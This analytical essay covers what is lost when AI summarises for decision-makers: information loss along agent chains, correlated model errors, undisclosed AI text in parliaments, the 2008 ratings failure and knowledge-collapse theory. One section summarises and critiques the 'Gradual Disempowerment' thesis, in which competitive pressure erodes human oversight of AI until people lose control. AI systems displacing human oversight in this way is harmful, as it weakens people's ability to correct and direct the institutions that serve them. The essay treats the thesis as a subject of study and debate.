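Organisations that use the same model can all miss the same problem. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears in ten agencies, each with three layers of summary, and each layer has a 10% chance of leaving it out. If all the layers miss things independently, the chance that no agency's leaders learn of the fraud is about two in a million. If every layer in every agency uses the same model, which drops the same 10% of exceptions each time, the chance is one in ten. The agencies can't discover the gap by comparing their reports, because the same exceptions are missing from all of them.

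### What repeated rewriting removes

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations along a chain of 100 AI agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. Across 100 runs of the chain, an average of fewer than 9 of the article's 26 details survived. Names, places and the main sum of money tended to last, while quotations, hedges and supporting evidence tended to disappear.

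Texts that began with different degrees of certainty also drifted towards moderate confidence, so very tentative claims became firmer. People who read the chains' output found it more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

The experiment used a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and its instruction to share the important parts makes omissions more likely. The chains were also far longer than most real ones, but most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, so shorter chains aren't necessarily safe.

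Models can also lose content they were asked to keep. In Laban, Schnabel and Neville's *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited documents from 52 professional fields and then had to undo each edit. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them again. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

Three leading models of spring 2026 lost or corrupted about 5% of the content on average after one edit and its reversal, and about 25% after ten such pairs. Nearly all the models tested handled Python code without loss, but they did much worse in most other fields. Nobody checked the documents between steps, though a careful office would.

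Newer models are probably better, since GPT-4o, an older model, lost 85% in the same test. But the Home Office uses GPT-4o for its asylum summaries, so an organisation can't assume that its own tool has improved.

How much a text is distorted also depends on how an organisation sets up the chain. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small, older models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a lorry driver's fine became compensation for a car. Chains through French distorted the texts much less, and stricter instructions also reduced the distortion.

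### Whether different models miss the same things

When an organisation checks one AI model's answer against a leading model from another company, the second opinion may be less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

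Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are justified, because the firms all had the same job description and any competent recruiter would turn down some of the applicants. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has fewer places left to try.

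A standard formula converts similarity into an equivalent number of independent readers:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where n is the number of readers and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Working together they got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one managed alone.

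*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, even though different companies built these models. The models may have learned from much of the same text. But the correlations overstate how much the models share flaws, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

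Jo (2026) makes a related objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that two models can agree more than chance predicts simply because both find the same questions hard. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only identical wrong answers, but people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Human readers also share schooling, newspapers and prejudices. To find out whether switching to AI makes blind spots more alike, researchers would need to compare what models and people miss in the same files.

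Each organisation may have good reason to choose a shared tool even if it creates shared blind spots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker individually but leave society worse off when everyone uses it. The paper also cites research showing that equally accurate models can give different results for the same person, which suggests that organisations could use more varied models without losing accuracy.

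*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that pool what people know. In its model, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

### AI-written text in parliaments

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Edinburgh Napier University have measured how much AI-written text enters the parliamentary record. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained software on texts from before ChatGPT and AI-written versions of them. They then applied it to 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are proposals from members:

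| Share of texts flagged | 2021 (UK) or 2021–22 (Sweden) | 2026 to April (UK) or 2025–26 (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, text as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The 2021 texts predate ChatGPT, so those the software flagged are almost certainly false alarms. If its false alarm rate hasn't changed, about 13% of recent UK statements contain an AI-written paragraph. The researchers found no text that disclosed AI use.

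Information can change as it passes along a chain of people too, as some of the study's press coverage in September 2026 shows. The researchers had deliberately left out transcribed speeches, but Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches, and LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* also described the UK texts as speeches.

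The Economist did analyse speeches, in an article also from September. Using a detection tool called Pangram, it found that AI drafted about one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. More than half of MPs barely used AI for speeches, and ministers and party leaders seemed to use it rarely. Pangram's makers claim one false alarm per 24,000 texts, and the tool flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT's release.

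Admissions by Dutch politicians give some confirmation that Pangram, an AI-text detector, works. Qazinform's *AI in parliament?* reports that journalists used it to identify 68 of the 150 members of the Dutch lower house as having given speeches with AI-generated text. All 68 acknowledged using AI, though they said it was mainly to improve their sentences, shorten texts or refine arguments.

Detection software can identify AI wording, but it can't show who examined the evidence. For example, an MP might spend a morning with flooded householders and then have AI tidy up the speech. One British MP told The Economist that time saved on speechwriting went into helping constituents, which could give an MP more direct contact with the evidence.

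Politicians have also long had speechwriters. *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*, another Economist article, published in Mint, accepts this but argues that writing an argument down tightens it, and that giving the job to an aide is better than skipping it. The aide at least has to think about the evidence and can raise doubts with the politician.

AI already sorts consultation responses in Britain and summarises bills for some members of Congress, and it has generated a CIA report. One AI can therefore easily end up summarising text that another AI wrote, but it is not known how often this happens or how often a person reads the text in between.

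### A market that relied on ratings

Investors went through something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled thousands of US home loans and sold investors the right to a share of the repayments. The underlying loan files contained each borrower's income and a valuation of the house, but few investors read them. Most relied on a rating from Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch, whose top grade, AAA, meant that losses were extremely unlikely.

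Relying on credit ratings was reasonable for each investor. Reading thousands of loan files was impractical, AAA ratings had a good record for company bonds, and many financial rules treated AAA investments as safe. But the rating agencies mostly relied on data from the banks and on statistical models that greatly underestimated the chance of house prices falling nationwide. When prices did fall, investments that had seemed unrelated failed together.

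The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

Some people had looked at the originals. According to the commission, the firm Clayton Holdings checked samples of loans for the banks and found that 28% failed to meet the required standards. The banks accepted 39% of those anyway, and investors generally didn't hear about it. Reading the originals is therefore not enough if the findings don't reach the people taking the risk.

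The comparison with AI is limited because the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient that a summarising tool doesn't have. But investors who compared two agencies' ratings gained little protection, because both agencies relied on similar models. An office that checks one AI system with another could have the same problem.

### Gradual disempowerment

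*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its economy, culture and governments without any AI system deliberately seizing power.

The argument is that institutions serve people reasonably well because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions need people to do their work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has to keep them fairly content. If it could run on AI and tax the profits of AI companies, it would have less reason to care what citizens want. AI could also give it more influence over what they believe, which would make voting and protest less effective.

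Competition pushes organisations to delegate more to AI, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. People also invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace. Change in one part of society makes change in another harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing politics. Kulveit and colleagues therefore believe that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the outcome, and that nobody has a convincing plan to do so.

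Delegated reading could be an early part of this process. Officials who no longer read the files are less likely to notice when their agency is failing the people it serves, and they lose the chance to object.

The theory assumes that AI will become cheaper or better than people at nearly all mental work, that institutions mainly serve those they depend on, and that people won't organise in time to stop it. The second assumption is the easiest to dispute. Pensioners do little paid work, but they have considerable political power because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that a state without workers has no precedent. The lack of precedent also makes the theory very hard to test, and the theory gives no date or probability for the outcome.

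### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a narrower, mathematical theory. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor is rewarded for treating the patient, while the benefit of the added knowledge goes to everyone else.

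AI advice about the patient gives the doctor less reason to make that effort. Each doctor may be better off, but the profession learns less. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so somebody has to keep renewing it. In simplified notation, the model's rule is:

next year's knowledge = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (K + L) + D]

where K is this year's stock of general knowledge, L is what people's learning adds to it and D is how quickly the world changes. If D is 0.1 and L is 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5. If AI permanently halves L to 2.5, the stock falls to about 3.9 and then stops falling. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that less learning doesn't have to cause a collapse.

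In the model, knowledge collapses only if people keep putting less effort into learning as general knowledge shrinks. They have a reason to, because studying a particular case is less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge declines but settles above zero. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses it all. Once AI advice is accurate enough, a community that responds this strongly loses all its knowledge, however much it starts with.

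The threshold of 4 seems high because most estimates of how much individuals' working hours respond to pay are below 1, although effort at learning could respond more strongly. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language account of the model, adds that AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it where learning is hard to avoid, as in professions with compulsory training.

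Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical. The main version assumes that advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge, and that AI neither discovers general knowledge nor helps people share it. They also test versions where AI does both. If AI steadily produces some new knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

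Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, consider the assumption that AI cannot add general knowledge the weakest part of the model. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI can also help a doctor turn an unusual case into a published report, so less effort might produce more shared knowledge. Nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which determines whether a collapse is possible.

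In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so nobody in it grows old and teaches the young. Robbins argues that adding overlapping generations would change the model's main results about stability.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found about a quarter fewer questions there in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and places where access to it was restricted. People were clearly sharing less on the site, but they may have moved the same discussions to private chats, and the study doesn't show that programmers as a group know less.

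The model also implies an unusual policy of temporarily banning this kind of AI advice and then permanently limiting its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically unrealistic, because no developer wants to make its product worse. They prefer making it easier for people to share what they learn, which always helps in the model.

### Why society may correct itself

People have long relied on others to observe the world for them. Almost nobody who knows the unemployment rate has seen any of the survey responses it is based on. The fair comparison for AI is with newspapers, statistics and staff, which also leave things out.

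Predictions that a new tool would ruin people's minds also have a poor record. Kallel and El Louadi note that Plato's Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful. They accept that AI is importantly different because it can replace reasoning as well as store the results. Another difference is who observes events or talks to sources. A newspaper report usually starts with a reporter who spoke to somebody, and rival papers send different reporters.

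AI can also give far more people access to original documents. Few charities could pay people to read 50,000 consultation responses, but many could now search them in an afternoon. In the example of the benefits form, a charity with access to the forms might ask AI what parents had written in the margins and find the problem immediately. A specific question can bring out details that the same model leaves out of a general summary. People with different concerns will ask different questions, which may partly make up for a lack of variety among models.

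This only works if outsiders can get the documents. They can usually read a parliamentary debate, but benefits forms, asylum interviews and loan files are confidential.

Competition and failure can also correct errors. Before 2008, a few investors studied the loans behind mortgage securities and made fortunes by betting against the securities. In 2010, Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. But the market corrected itself only after enormous losses, and it could because defaults were visible. A parent who loses a benefit because nobody read a note in the margin may never find out why, and no competitor makes money by finding the mistake.

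Kallel and El Louadi suggest checking whether the losses are real by testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they know, and whether people use the time they save for other work that adds to public knowledge. For delegated reading, a government could record how many people opened the originals before each important decision.

Society also doesn't need everyone to read the originals. If one form in 100 has a note about shared custody, an auditor whose staff still read 500 random forms a year has more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one such note. At ten minutes a form, the reading takes about 83 hours. If the auditor publishes what its staff find, every organisation that relies on it benefits.
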